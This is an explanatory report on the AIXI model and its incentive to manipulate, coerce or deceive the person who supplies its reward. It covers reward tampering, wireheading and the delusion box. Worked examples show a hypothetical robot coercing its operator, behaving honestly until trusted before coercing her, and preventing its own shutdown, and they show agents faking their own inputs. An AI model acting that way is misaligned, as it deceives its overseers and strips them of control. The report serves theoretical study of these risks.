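# Human-supplied reward in universal agents and the incentive to manipulate the person who gives it

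## What AIXI is and how reward reaches it

AIXI is a mathematical model of an ideal learning agent. Marcus Hutter, a computer scientist, first described it in 2000 in *A Theory of Universal Artificial Intelligence based on Algorithmic Complexity*. It is the standard example of a universal agent, meaning one defined to learn and act in every environment that a computer program could simulate. In each one, it tries to collect as much reward as it can, where reward is a number it receives at every step. A designer gives such an agent a task by making the number high when the task goes well.

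In the early proposals, a person watches the agent and decides what reward to send. An agent that can influence this person could get a high reward either by doing the task or by deceiving, coercing or replacing the person. Whether it has reason to do the latter depends on exactly what it maximises.

### The cycle of action and percept

*Universal Algorithmic Intelligence* (Hutter, 2003) describes a model in which an agent and its environment take turns. At each step k, the agent performs an action, and the environment then returns a percept, which consists of an observation (such as a camera image) and a reward. The history is the sequence of all actions and percepts so far.

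The agent's policy, its rule for choosing actions, takes the whole history as input. The next percept may also depend on the whole history, including something the agent did a thousand steps ago. Reward may be rare. In chess it could be +1 for a win, −1 for a loss and 0 at every other moment, so the agent has to work out which moves led to the win.

If the agent knew its environment, it would only need to plan, by comparing all policies and choosing the one with the largest expected sum of rewards. Hutter remarks that this part is not new. He designed AIXI for the case where the environment is unknown.

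### The formula, part by part

Hutter (2012), in *One Decade of Universal Artificial Intelligence*, writes the simplest version in one line. In compact notation it reads:

$$a_k = \arg\max_{a_k}\sum_{e_k}\;\cdots\;\max_{a_m}\sum_{e_m}\,\big[r_k+r_{k+1}+\cdots+r_m\big]\sum_{q\,:\,U(q,\,a_{1:m})\,=\,e_{1:m}}2^{-\ell(q)}$$

Here a is an action, e is a percept, and r is the reward in that percept. The index k is the present step, and m is the last step of the agent's life. The subscript 1:m means the sequence from step 1 to step m. The line is easiest to read from right to left.

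The last sum runs over programs q, each of which is a candidate environment. U, an idealised computer that can run any program, runs q on a sequence of actions to produce a sequence of observations and rewards. The sum includes only programs whose output matches the percepts the agent has already received, followed by the future percepts under consideration. AIXI learns by permanently eliminating programs that would have produced a different percept at any past step. Noisy environments need no separate treatment because they are mixtures of deterministic ones.

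Every program q that fits the data so far has weight 2<sup>−ℓ(q)</sup>, where ℓ(q) is its length in bits, so each extra bit halves the weight. This weighting is the universal prior, which Ray Solomonoff proposed in 1964 for predicting sequences. It keeps every hypothesis that fits the data and favours the simpler ones.

The square brackets contain the quantity to maximise, the sum of rewards from now to step m. In front of them, each "max" is a choice of action, and each sum is an average over the percepts that might follow, with weights from the surviving programs. The two alternate because the agent sees percept k before it chooses action k+1. A chess program searches ahead in much the same way, except that it assumes the opponent's best reply where AIXI takes an average.

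A small invented example illustrates the alternation. Suppose an agent has two buttons and two steps left, and only two programs fit its history (there are always infinitely many in reality). Under the first program, which is 10 bits long, button A gives a reward of 1 and button B gives 0. Under the second, which is 13 bits long, the rewards are reversed. The programs are weighted 8 to 1, so their probabilities are 8/9 and 1/9. If the agent had to fix both presses in advance, its best plan would be to press A twice, for an expected reward of 16/9, or about 1.78. The formula gives a better plan, which is to press A, look at the reward, and switch to B if it was 0. The expected reward is then 8/9 × 2 + 1/9 × 1 = 17/9, or about 1.89. Information has value because it improves later choices, so AIXI explores without a separate instruction to do so.

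The number m sets the horizon, which is how many future steps the agent considers when choosing an action. Other versions replace the fixed lifetime with a discount factor that shrinks distant rewards. For tasks without a fixed end, no horizon or discount factor is uniquely right, but the choice affects how the agent behaves. An agent with a long horizon will accept many steps of low reward if enough high reward follows.

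### An upper bound that no computer can reach

No computer can run AIXI, because the last sum requires knowing which programs ever deliver the required output, and no general procedure can determine whether a program halts, as *A Gentle Introduction to Quantum Computing Algorithms with Applications to Universal Prediction* (2020) explains. Hutter calls AIXI limit-computable, meaning that a computer could produce better and better approximations that eventually settle on the right action, but there is no way to tell when they have settled. He also constructed a bounded version, AIXItl, which limits running time to t and program length to l. Its computing time is on the order of t·2<sup>l</sup>, still far too long for practical use. A much rougher approximation, MC-AIXI-CTW, learned to play tic-tac-toe, Pac-Man and a simplified form of poker by trial and error, without being given the rules.

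AIXI is a theoretical upper bound, and current work still uses it as one. *From AGI to ASI* (2026), by a Google DeepMind team including Hutter, Genewein and Franklin, places AIXI at the top of a scale of machine intelligence called the Legg-Hutter score, which is an agent's average performance over all computable tasks, with more weight on simpler tasks. *Embedded Universal Predictive Intelligence* (2025) calls AIXI a theoretical gold standard for single-agent reinforcement learning, the study of agents that learn from reward. Outside the literature on AIXI, *Hey Pentti, We Did It!* (2025), a paper about a version of the programming language Lisp, cites it as a "well-defined upper bound on rational behaviour".

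The bound means that no agent earns more reward than AIXI on average, when environments are weighted by the universal prior. Other agents can still earn more in particular environments. The prior depends on the choice of the machine U, and some choices are bad. *Embedded Universal Predictive Intelligence* describes the "dogmatic prior" of Jan Leike and Hutter, under which the agent starts out nearly certain that any departure from some arbitrary policy will bring zero reward forever. Such an agent may never depart from that policy, and so never discover the mistake. Genewein and colleagues also concede that the theory has not been the main driver of modern AI. Still, the bound implies that if AIXI has reason to manipulate the person who rewards it, lack of intelligence is not the explanation, and a more intelligent agent with the same aim would not solve the problem. The formula alone cannot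 settle whether a trained system shares that reason.

### Reward as something the environment produces

In the formula, the reward r is part of the percept e, which the program q outputs. *The World Is Bigger!* (2025) describes the same arrangement in terms of machines, in which the environment reads the agent's actions from one tape and writes observation and reward together on another. No part of AIXI computes the reward or checks whether the agent has deserved it.

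In 2003 Hutter wrote that eventually "we (humans) will be the environment", and he welcomed this because humans want to dictate what is good and what is wrong. But this makes the person who decides the reward, the reward-giver, part of the environment in the same way as a chessboard or the weather. She is part of what q computes, and the agent's actions can affect her. The same is true of the rest of the reward channel, the physical route by which reward reaches the agent: her judgement, her hand, the button, and the cable. By 2012 Hutter had included manipulating or threatening the teacher in a list of open questions about an AIXI robot let loose in society.

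A reward-maximising agent chooses the actions that it expects to yield the largest total reward, a number that the environment delivers. A utility-maximising agent instead scores histories with its own utility function, so reward counts only as far as that function gives it weight. *Value Under Ignorance in Universal Artificial Intelligence* (Wyeth and Hutter, 2025) constructs a generalised AIXI of this second kind.

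### An agent outside its world

Hutter's 2003 model consists of two machines, the agent and the environment, which share one tape for actions and one for percepts. Each machine also has a work tape that the other cannot access, so the environment can send the agent any percept but cannot change how the agent chooses. In *Formalizing Embeddedness Failures in Universal Artificial Intelligence*, Wyeth and Hutter (2025) call AIXI a Cartesian dualist for this reason. They compare it to a person playing a video game, who watches the screen and presses buttons and has no reason to think the game is simulating him.

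*Embedded Agency* (Demski and Garrabrant, 2019) draws the same contrast with two characters. Alexei plays a video game and can hold every possible version of it in his head. Emmy acts in the real world. She is smaller than that world and made of the same parts, and things in it can alter her. AIXI is in Alexei's position because the environments it considers are all computable and AIXI is not, so none of them contains AIXI.

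Under this assumption, AIXI can influence anything that happens before a reward reaches its percept tape, including the behavior of whoever gives the reward. Whatever processes the reward after that is safe from tampering by definition, so AIXI cannot rewrite its own formula and nobody else can correct it. In a physical machine, however, the memory that stores rewards and the code that adds them up are part of the world, and the machine or its owners might be able to change them.

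Several attempts have been made to place the agent inside its environment. Researchers at the Machine Intelligence Research Institute added a special oracle to the class of candidate environments, so that the agent and its environments have the same level of computability. Wyeth and Hutter think highly of this version, though it still assumes unlimited computing power. They also analyse the most direct change, an agent that predicts both its own actions and its percepts with one universal distribution. Its predictions can fail if an adversary picks the actions, even in an environment where each percept merely repeats the preceding action. Rescaling the probabilities to add up to 1 lets the agent learn to predict deterministic environments. Nobody knows whether the failure would arise when the agent picks its own actions.

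### Incentive, tampering and wireheading

Most of the terms for what can go wrong come from *Reward Tampering Problems and Solutions in Reinforcement Learning* (Everitt, Hutter and colleagues, 2021). Observed reward, which AIXI maximises, is the number the agent receives. Intended reward is the number it would receive if reward tracked the task as the designer meant.

An agent has an incentive, or instrumental goal, to cause an event if it can cause the event and the event increases what the agent maximises. This definition does not require the agent to be malicious or even aware. An agent that already receives the maximal reward in every situation has no incentive to interfere, and an agent too weak to find a way to interfere that increases its reward may never act on the incentive.

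Reward tampering is improper influence by the agent on the process that produces its reward. It comes in two kinds:

- **Reward function tampering** changes the rule that turns information about the world into reward, or the human feedback that sets the rule. Everitt and colleagues imagine a machine that receives wireless updates from its manufacturer and works out how to send itself one, with a reward rule that always gives the maximum.
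- **Input tampering** leaves the rule alone and falsifies the information on which it operates. Their example is a self-driving car that finds a bug in its GPS receiver, appears to be at its destination, and stops driving.

When a person decides the reward, the agent may manipulate her either by changing the rule she uses or by giving her false input. It changes the rule if it threatens her until she rewards it regardless of its work. If it shows her a staged picture of finished work, she still applies the same rule, but to false input.

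Tampering differs from exploiting a badly written rule. A father pays his daughter a coin for every book she reads, and she reads the thinnest picture books in the house. She has exploited the rule, and he should have written a better one. If she instead adds marks to the tally he keeps on the fridge, she has tampered with it, and a better rule about which books count would not have helped. The two categories can overlap. Everitt and colleagues describe input tampering as a special kind of gaming, in which the rule is applied to false information.

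A reward of 1 given for good work and a reward of 1 given under threat enter the sum in the AIXI formula in the same way, so the formula does not distinguish between them. To call one of them tampering, someone has to specify which part of the environment is the reward process and under what conditions the designer expected it to work.

Wireheading is an older, looser term for an agent seizing or short-circuiting its own reward signal. Some authors use it only for changes to the reward program or its output, while others use it for nearly everything described above. The classic case comes from rat experiments that James Olds and Peter Milner published in 1954. The rats could press a button to activate an electrode in the brain's pleasure centre, and they kept pressing it and forgot to eat and sleep.

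## AIXI with a human teacher who hands out the reward

Most of the agents in Hutter's early examples have no body and predict sequences, gamble or play games. He introduces human teachers when he turns to robots. In 2012 Hutter asked readers to picture a humanoid robot like Honda's ASIMO with an AIXI brain. Its observations are camera images, microphone signals and other sensor readings, and its actions drive a loudspeaker and the motors in its limbs. Its reward depends partly on its own condition, such as its battery level and the state of its body, and partly on one or more teachers, who reward or punish what it does.

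### A robot that starts with no knowledge

The first part of the reward addresses a practical problem that Hutter had described in 2003. A robot rewarded for doing a task will look after itself to some extent, because damaged hardware does the task worse and earns less reward. But a robot may work perfectly until its battery is nearly empty and then stop, after which its reward is zero forever and it has no chance to learn from the experience. Hutter concluded that a robot in the real world needs some built-in abilities to survive. Animals have reflexes, inborn behaviour, an internal reward tied to the state of their organs and, in some species, a protected childhood. He thought robot builders could use the same range of solutions.

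AIXI is an extreme case because it starts with essentially no knowledge of the world and has to learn even vision, language and movement. Without a teacher, it would run out of battery. Hutter thought the teacher could be quite crude, as long as the reward tends to be right. He also expected AIXI to listen to a teacher who gives it information as well as reward, since this lets it learn faster. He advised starting with simple tasks and giving positive reward to roughly the better half of the agent's outputs, which makes the reward as informative as possible.

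Hutter thought that much of the robot's later behaviour would depend on its upbringing. But upbringing can affect AIXI only through its history, by changing which programs still fit the data and so what the robot expects to happen. The sum that the robot maximises stays the same. If a teacher has shown it that people respond badly to threats, it will avoid threats only as long as it keeps predicting that response.

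### Early warnings

In April 2002 Hutter announced his theory on an internet mailing list, and the computer engineer Wei Dai replied the next day. Dai (2002), in *Re: decision theory papers*, pointed out that Hutter's model places the agent's real goals in the environment, in whatever process evaluates its decisions. He argued that unless this process is as intelligent as the agent, the agent will exploit the process's weaknesses and collect reward without accomplishing anything. He gave drug abuse as a human example, and added that simply assuming a clever enough evaluator only shifts the problem elsewhere.

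Dai wanted to put the evaluation inside the agent instead. The agent's objectives would then have to concern the state of the world, not only the information that reaches the agent. Otherwise, he argued, the model could not explain why people care about things they will never see, such as what happens after they die. He expected this approach to be very difficult, because there was little theory about the internal states of arbitrary programs.

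If the evaluator is a human teacher, Dai's condition fails once the agent becomes more intelligent than the teacher. Hutter wrote in 2003 that sufficiently intelligent agents may increase their rewards "by psychologically manipulating their human 'teachers', or by ...". The same passage appears almost word for word on pages 238 and 239 of his 2005 book *Universal Artificial Intelligence*. Hutter called this a general sociological problem that successful AI will cause and said it wasn't specific to AIXI, because every intelligence superior to humans can manipulate them.

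That argument shows that such an agent would be able to manipulate its teacher, but not that it would have an incentive to. Hutter is right that the problem extends well beyond AIXI, since any agent that maximises reward from a human could face the same incentive, but it does not follow that every intelligent agent would have it.

Hutter was less worried that AIXI would hack its reward directly than that it would manipulate a human teacher, a risk about which he offered no similar reassurance. Where there are no humans to manipulate, for example because the reward serves the agent's survival, he thought AIXI might interfere with its own reward feedback but probably would not, because hacking is unlikely to help it survive in the long term. He compared this to the way most people avoid hard drugs.

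Hutter's 2012 list of questions about the robot has the same gap, since he gave no answer on whether it would manipulate or threaten its teacher. He did answer whether it would take drugs, meaning hack its reward system. He wrote "likely no", though he referred readers to a 2011 paper by Mark Ring and Laurent Orseau on agents that can alter their own inputs. He also thought the robot would likely improve itself. He said that some of the questions needed rigorous investigation before anyone risked letting such a robot loose in society.

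### The operator example

In an example invented for this report, a robot works for an operator who sends it a reward between 0 and 1 at every step. Honest work earns 0.7 a step. The robot could instead coerce the operator, which takes 10 steps and earns nothing until it is done. The coercion succeeds with probability 0.9, and the robot then receives a reward of 1 at every step for the rest of its life. If it fails, the robot receives 0 from then on.

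Suppose m steps remain. Working brings a total reward of 0.7m, and coercion brings an expected total of 0.9(m − 10) for m ≥ 10. The two are equal when 0.2m = 9, so m = 45.

| Steps left | Working | Coercion |
|---|---|---|
| 20 | 14 | 9 |
| 45 | 31.5 | 31.5 |
| 100 | 70 | 81 |
| 1,000 | 700 | 891 |

A reward-maximising robot works if it has fewer than 45 steps left and coerces the operator if it has more. Coercion means 10 steps without reward, but over a long life that loss matters very little, and the robot compares an average of 0.9 a step from coercion with 0.7 from working.

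The robot also has no reason to delay the coercion. If it works for n steps first, its expected total reward is 0.7n + 0.9(m − n − 10), so each step of delay lowers the total by 0.2. This changes if waiting makes coercion more likely to succeed. Suppose the probability of success is 0.75 now but would be 0.95 after 100 steps of honest work, perhaps because the operator has come to trust the robot. With 1,000 steps left, the expected total is about 743 if the robot coerces now and about 916 if it waits. It would then work honestly for 100 steps, behaving during that time just like a robot with no such plan.

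A discount factor gives a similar result. Suppose the robot has no fixed lifetime, but each step counts g times as much as the one before, where g is less than 1. Working is then worth 0.7/(1 − g) and coercion is worth 0.9g<sup>10</sup>/(1 − g). The robot coerces when g<sup>10</sup> is greater than 7/9, or g is above about 0.975, so it works at g = 0.97 and coerces at g = 0.98. A designer who sets the discount factor for some other reason could easily cross this threshold without noticing.

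The incentive to coerce the operator depends on the chance of success as well as the horizon. If coercion succeeds with probability p, its expected reward is p(m − 10). When p is 0.7 or less, this is always smaller than 0.7m, so the robot has no incentive to coerce the operator, however far ahead it plans. When p is just above 0.7, coercion is worthwhile only over a long horizon. The break-even point is 80 steps at p = 0.8 and 710 steps at p = 0.71.

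That result assumes that failure is permanent. If the robot can instead return to honest work after a failed attempt, it expects a reward of 0.7 + 0.3p per step once the 10 steps are over, which is more than 0.7 for any p above zero. Even a 1% chance of success is worth trying if more than about 2,340 steps remain. So the operator also needs to be able to punish a failed attempt for a long time, which she cannot do if she never notices it.

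The teacher could also give more reward for honest work. If it earned 0.95 a step, coercion with a 0.9 chance of success would never be worthwhile. But the robot would learn little about which outputs are good if almost everything earned nearly full reward. Hutter's training advice favors the opposite approach. Giving 1 to the better half of the outputs and 0 to the rest teaches the robot the most, but honest work then earns only about 0.5 a step on average. The robot therefore has a lot to gain by taking control, and coercion is worthwhile whenever at least 23 steps remain.

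### When tampering shortens life and when it secures it

Hutter's argument for restraint was that hacking the reward would be bad for the agent's survival. Wyeth and Hutter illustrate their definition of value with a small calculation that also shows how a risk to survival can outweigh a larger reward. At every step, an agent chooses between a safe action with reward 1 and a dangerous one with reward 2. The dangerous action has a 50% chance of ending the interaction for good, and each step's reward counts half as much as the previous step's. Always choosing the safe action is worth 1, while always choosing the dangerous one is worth only 2/3 because the interaction is likely to end before the agent can collect much reward.

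The same can happen in the operator example. Suppose the robot would run for 1,000 steps and earn 700 if it worked, but depends on the operator to charge its battery. If it successfully coerces her, nobody charges it, and it stops after L more steps. Coercion is then worth 0.9L, which exceeds 700 only if L is at least 778. A robot that needs its operator to keep it running therefore has good reason not to coerce her, and Hutter's comparison with hard drugs fits this case.

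Now suppose that at every step there is a 1% chance that the operator switches the robot off permanently. Over a possible lifetime of 1,000 steps, honest work is then worth only about 70, because the robot will probably be switched off long before the end. Coercion is worth about 81 if it leaves the risk of shutdown unchanged. If successful coercion also prevents her from switching the robot off, it is worth about 806, so avoiding shutdown is now the robot's main reason to coerce her.

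So Hutter's argument holds only when tampering shortens the agent's life. His own account of the battery suggests that the case where tampering helps the agent survive deserves attention. If a robot maintains its hardware because a breakdown would lower its reward, it also has a reason to stop anyone from switching it off. The comparison with drugs assumes that tampering harms the agent as drugs harm the user, but an agent that seized the reward button and then protected its power supply would not harm itself in this way.

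AIXI values survival only as a means to reward. Hutter thought in 2012 that it would likely commit suicide if its upbringing had led it to expect maximal reward forever after death. Agents can also become suicidal if their rewards are all negative and death counts as zero, according to earlier work that Wyeth and Hutter mention. Suppose we subtracted 1 from every reward in the operator example but still counted death as zero. Honest work would then earn −0.3 a step, and the best possible reward would be 0, the same as for death, so fear of death would not restrain the robot from anything.

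### Whether AIXI would discover the option

In the operator example, the robot already knows that coercion works nine times out of ten. AIXI would have to estimate this, and it may never have threatened anyone. Its estimate is the total weight of the programs that fit its history and in which coercion succeeds. Leike and Hutter (2015) note in *Bad Universal Priors and Notions of Optimality* that AIXI learns to predict the value of the actions it takes, but generally not of those it does not take. Its estimate for coercion could therefore be far too high or far too low, and remain so.

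Unless its prior is peculiar, AIXI could learn from watching people to expect that threats work, without ever making one itself. A robot that lives among people will see some of them give in to threats. A short program that explains these observations will probably model the operator as another person who might give in. A program with an added rule that any threat by this particular robot brings zero reward forever would fit the past equally well, but it would be longer. If the rule took 20 extra bits, the program would have about a millionth of the shorter program's weight.

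Leike and Hutter prove that for every computable policy there is a dogmatic prior, which makes AIXI expect little or no reward if it departs from that policy. AIXI then follows the policy as long as the policy's expected future reward does not fall too close to zero. If the policy is honest work, the robot receives a reward of 0.7 per step and never learns that coercion would bring more.

An operator could not safely rely on this. If she gave almost no reward for honest work, obedience would seem hardly better than the feared punishment, and the prior might no longer keep the robot to its policy. The theorem also applies to every computable policy, including bad ones. A different prior could commit AIXI to threatening its operator for as long as the threats brought enough reward.

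Leike and Hutter construct another prior, the indifference prior, for agents with a fixed lifetime of m steps. They redefine the machine U so that every program begins with m bits that scramble the agent's first m actions before the environment receives them. Because all scrambling patterns are equally likely, every action leads to the same expected percepts. Working and coercing therefore have equal value to the agent, and its choice depends on how it breaks ties. Leike and Hutter concede that this machine is unnatural, since all its programs are longer than m bits, and that the result no longer holds if the agent's lifetime increases but the machine stays the same.

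Both priors block learning in general, so they would also stop AIXI from discovering better ways to do its job. Leike and Hutter mention one remedy, adding a component that makes AIXI explore more. This would help it discover useful actions that it had wrongly dismissed, but it could also try manipulating the teacher.

### A disputed concession

Eliezer Yudkowsky, a researcher at the Singularity Institute (now the Machine Intelligence Research Institute), attributed a much stronger view to Hutter. He wrote that Hutter had realised, after talking with people from the institute, that AIXI would kill its users and seize its reward button. When a reader asked Hutter about this, he replied that he had never said it and that these were mainly open questions.

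Yudkowsky acknowledged that he might have misremembered, but he also recalled Hutter responding to the concern by inventing a variant of AIXI with extremely steep discounting, which would stay in its box and press its button as long as it did not expect to be disturbed in the next five seconds. A colleague remembered overhearing a similar conversation, but between Yudkowsky and the AI researcher Jürgen Schmidhuber. It is unclear from these recollections what Hutter said. In his published remarks from the period, he mentioned manipulation and threats, and by 2012 he was asking, without giving an answer, whether pure reward maximisers would be killers or friendly.

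Yudkowsky had also debated AIXI on a mailing list in 2003 with Shane Legg, who had proofread Hutter's article of that year. Yudkowsky claimed that there was a fair challenge, scored only by reward, that a human could solve and the bounded version AIXItl could not. He explicitly set safety aside, so the exchange does not help here.

The steeply discounted variant would protect the operator only from plans that take time. With g = 0.5 in the operator example, a reward 10 steps away counts for about a thousandth of its value, so the robot works instead of coercing the operator. But if coercion took effect immediately, it would yield 0.9 a step against 0.7 for working, and no discount factor would remove the incentive. Steep discounting also makes the robot useless for any job whose reward comes late, a drawback that matters for later designs with short episodes too.

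### Hutter's later position

Hutter's later papers are less reassuring. *Asymptotically Unambitious Artificial General Intelligence* (2020), which he wrote with two co-authors, says that AIXI "cannot be made to solve arbitrary tasks" because it eventually degenerates into reward hijacking. It cites Ring and Orseau's 2011 paper for this claim, which Hutter had mentioned in 2012 as a possible exception to his "likely no".

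In their 2025 paper on utility functions, Wyeth and Hutter write that AIXI's drive to maximise expected reward would arguably lead it to seek power as a means to that end, even at its creators' expense and no matter what form of rewards they chose to give. In 2003 Hutter had blamed superhuman intelligence in general. He and Wyeth now blame the goal of maximising reward, a problem that a more careful teacher would not be enough to fix.

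They do not prove this claim, relying instead on a 2022 argument about advanced agents that Hutter co-wrote. The operator example alone would not justify the claim, because the agent in it has no incentive to coerce the operator if honest work already earns the maximum reward, or if coercion is unlikely enough to succeed and failure is permanent. The stronger conclusion requires assuming that a sufficiently capable agent will find a way of taking control that is reliable enough to be worth attempting.

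Wyeth and Hutter respond with their generalised AIXI, which maximises utility instead of reward, and they prove that it has an optimal policy for any continuous utility function. They suggest that, for AI alignment, designers may want a modular utility function that the user can specify. The proof does not show which function the user should choose, and one that added up the rewards would bring back the original AIXI.

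## Agents that can alter their own inputs: the delusion box

Hutter wrote that a robot would "likely" not hack its own reward, but he referred readers to a paper that argues the opposite, *Delusion, Survival, and Intelligent Agents* (2011). In it, Mark Ring and Laurent Orseau consider what an agent modelled on AIXI would do if it could control its own inputs. They call the mechanism that gives it this control a delusion box. The box represents any real-world means of changing an agent's percepts just before they arrive, such as access to the hardware that delivers its reward.

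### The box and its program

Ring and Orseau split the environment into two parts. The inner environment is the world in the ordinary sense, including any people in it. The delusion box sits between the inner environment and the agent. Each action also has two parts, written $a_t = \langle d_t, a^e_t\rangle$. The second part, $a^e_t$, acts on the inner environment, for example by moving a limb. The first part, $d_t$, is a program for the box to run. If the inner environment sends out the percept $o^e_t$, the agent receives

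$$o_t = d_t(o^e_t).$$

At first the box runs a program that changes nothing. The agent can replace that program with one that alters the reward, the camera image or the whole percept.

Ring and Orseau make two assumptions about the box. First, the inner environment has no access to the program, so nothing in the world reacts to it. Second, the agent does not know at the start that the box exists, but it has explored enough to assign its existence a probability, P(DB), as high as the argument requires. The second assumption is strong, because AIXI can stay wrong forever about actions it never takes.

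The paper compares four agents that all plan as AIXI does and differ only in the utility they assign to a history h and in which future steps they count. In the table, ρ(h) is the agent's prior probability of h, the total weight of the programs that would have produced it.

| Agent | Utility | Steps that count |
|---|---|---|
| Reward-maximising | The reward in the latest percept | The next m steps, equally |
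| Goal-seeking | 1 at the step when its observations satisfy the goal, otherwise 0 | All steps, each worth half the one before |
| Prediction-seeking | 1 for each percept it predicts correctly, otherwise 0 | The next m steps, equally |
| Knowledge-seeking | −ρ(h), so an improbable history scores higher | Only the step m steps ahead |

According to Ring and Orseau, the first three agents will use the box and the fourth will not use it consistently. They present these claims as "statements" with "arguments", and say they offer proofs only where possible. Hibbard (2011), in *Model-based Utility Functions*, judges the arguments about the first three agents to be formally written but not complete proofs. He adds that these arguments do not depend on AIXI's particular prior.

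### The reward-maximising agent

This agent can program the box to replace every reward with 1. Let r̄ be the average reward it expects per step without the box. If it tries to use the box, it expects at least P(DB) per step, even if it would get nothing in worlds that have no box. If it does not try, it expects at most P(DB)·r̄ + (1 − P(DB)), even if worlds without a box would give it perfect reward. The first amount is larger once

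$$P(DB) > \frac{1}{2-\bar r}.$$

For the robot in the operator example, which earns 0.7 a step by honest work, the threshold is about 0.77. This bound is cautious because all its assumptions count against using the box. If honest work earns 0.7 whether or not a box exists, a probability above 0.7 is enough. If the robot loses no reward by sending a program to a box that isn't there, any probability above zero is enough. At r̄ = 1 the threshold is 1, so the agent has no incentive to use the box.

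Unlike coercing the operator, using the box involves no delay. The agent receives a reward of 1 instead of 0.7 from the next step, so once it is confident that the box exists, it will use the box even if it looks only one step ahead.

The agent needs to overwrite only the reward and can leave the rest of the percept unchanged. *Avoiding Wireheading with Value Reinforcement Learning* (2016) later keeps only this part of the box, a function that turns the reward the world would have delivered into the reward the agent observes. Ring and Orseau compare this to human drug use, except that the agent can still reason and still receives information about the world.

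### A goal defined on observations

The goal-seeking agent receives no reward, so it has no reward-giver to manipulate. Its designer instead writes the goal into its utility function. But that function takes only observations as input, and the delusion box can supply those.

Suppose a robot's goal is to clean a kitchen, and its utility function counts the goal as achieved when the camera shows a clean kitchen. Cleaning takes eight steps, while the box could produce that image after one. Each step of delay halves the value of success, so cleaning is worth at most 2<sup>−8</sup> and the box is worth at least P(DB)·2<sup>−1</sup>. The robot therefore uses the box if P(DB) exceeds 2<sup>−7</sup>, or about 0.8%. In general, the threshold is 2 to the power of (steps to fake the goal minus steps to achieve it).

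The formula depends on the robot preferring faster results. If cleaning were as quick as faking the picture, the formula would give the robot no reason to use the box. A more patient robot would gain less from using the box, though it might still prefer it when real cleaning could fail.

So removing the reward does not remove the incentive to tamper. The robot's utility depends on the picture, and the kitchen matters only as one way to obtain it. The same is true if the goal is to hear the operator say that she is satisfied, since the box can play a recording of her voice. Everitt and colleagues later used causal diagrams to analyse this problem, which is called input tampering. The goal-seeking agent meets only half of Wei Dai's proposal, because it does the evaluation itself but evaluates its inputs rather than the state of the world. Hibbard's response to the delusion box supplies the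 other half by computing utility from a model of the world that the agent learns.

In *Wireheading, the Delusion Box and Model-Based Utility Functions*, Hibbard (2013) thinks the box is a precise analogy to Olds and Milner's rats when the agent maximises reward. An agent without a reward signal has no exact counterpart to the rats' electrode, but he considers the box a natural way to extend wireheading to such agents.

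### Prediction and knowledge

The prediction-seeking agent's goal is for its next percept to match its prediction. It will often predict wrongly in a complicated world, but never with a delusion box that always outputs the same picture. Each wrong prediction eliminates at least half the weight of the remaining programs, so an agent makes roughly −log<sub>2</sub> ρ(q) errors before it learns an environment q with prior weight ρ(q). Suppose the true world has prior weight 2<sup>−100</sup>, and all worlds that contain a box have a combined weight of 2<sup>−20</sup>. The agent then needs about 100 errors to learn its own world, but only about 20 to become confident that it has a box. It can then program the box to output a predictable sequence and avoid the remaining errors. To do this it must replace its percepts, so it stops seeing the world.

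The knowledge-seeking agent instead wants informative percepts, which are those that many of the surviving programs failed to predict. These programs then drop out and ρ(h) falls. Suppose the world would reveal ten facts in ten steps, and the agent considers each fact equally likely to be true or false. Watching the world would reduce ρ(h) by a factor of 1,024. Once the agent knows how the box works, telling it to print ten zeros would not reduce ρ(h) at all.

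In an interview with Luke Muehlhauser, *Laurent Orseau on Artificial General Intelligence* (2013), Orseau said that rewards are easy to fake, but that an agent cannot introduce new knowledge into its environment because it already knows what it would introduce. He thought knowledge-seeking might be the only non-trivial utility function with this property, though he was not certain.

The statement in the 2011 paper is narrower than this. It covers an idealised agent that already knows how its environment will respond but still scores histories with the prior of an agent that does not. Ring and Orseau expect the learning agent to behave similarly. They claim only that it will not use the box *consistently*, so it may still experiment to learn what the box does.

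The result also depends on what programs the box can run. *Ethical Artificial Intelligence* (2014) adds the condition that the box cannot generate all observations at random with equal probability. If it could, its output would be as improbable as any observations from the outside world, and the agent might keep using the box indefinitely.

### Telling knowledge from noise

Orseau had the same worry about the agent in the 2011 papers. In *Universal Knowledge-Seeking Agents*, he presents it as a fully autonomous agent that needs no teacher, and proves that it is strongly asymptotically optimal for a class of horizon functions, meaning that the value of its behaviour approaches the best possible value. But he told Muehlhauser that it works only in deterministic environments. Elsewhere, it may treat noise as information and stare at a detuned television forever, which he said "one could well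 consider" a form of self-delusion.

The remedy is to change what counts as knowledge. *Universal Reinforcement Learning Algorithms* (2017) defines three versions of the knowledge-seeking agent. Square and Shannon seek percepts they considered improbable, and Ring and Orseau's agent is the Square version. The third, KL-KSA, seeks information gain, which is a reduction in its uncertainty about which environment it is in.

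The Shannon agent and KL-KSA behave differently when they can look at either a lamp or a television. Both consider it equally likely that the lamp is always on or always off, and both are certain that the television shows black or white at random. The first look at the lamp is worth one bit to each agent, and later looks are worth nothing. Every look at the television is worth one bit to the Shannon agent but nothing to KL-KSA, since neither colour favours one hypothesis over another. After one look at the lamp, the Shannon agent therefore watches only the television. In a software demonstration on a small grid, the Square and Shannon agents got stuck on a tile that produces random observations and failed to explore, while KL-KSA ignored it.

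In *Universal Knowledge-Seeking Agents for Stochastic Environments*, Orseau, Lattimore and Hutter (2013) prove that KL-KSA does not count noise as information. They also show that it learns to predict the consequences of actions it does not take, which AIXI in general does not, and that it avoids traps it could never escape. In a trap where every action leads to the same observation, the agent could predict perfectly but would have nothing left to learn.

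An agent can mistake missing probability, as well as noise, for knowledge. The universal prior leaves some probability for the percepts ending, so the probabilities of the possible next percepts can add up to less than 1. Leike and Hutter (2015), in *On the Computability of Solomonoff Induction and Knowledge-Seeking*, give an example with two actions, of which only the first can reveal which of two worlds the agent is in. The entropy-seeking (Shannon) agent values that action at 0.432 and the useless one at 0.5. Rescaling the probabilities to add up to 1 corrects the error. Leike and Hutter also prove that, over a finite lifetime, a computer can approximate near-optimal versions of both the Shannon agent and KL-KSA in the limit.

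An agent that maximises reward can also include knowledge-seeking. Leike and Hutter describe Tor Lattimore's BayesExp, which explores like KL-KSA as long as it expects to learn more than a shrinking threshold, and otherwise pursues reward like AIXI. With a suitable discount function, the average gap between its expected reward and the best possible one shrinks to zero in every computable environment. If a permanently available box gives a reward of 1 per step and honest work gives 0.7, BayesExp can close that gap only by using the box almost all the time. BayesExp's exploration guarantees that it discovers the box, so we don't need to assume that it does.

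### What knowledge-seeking costs

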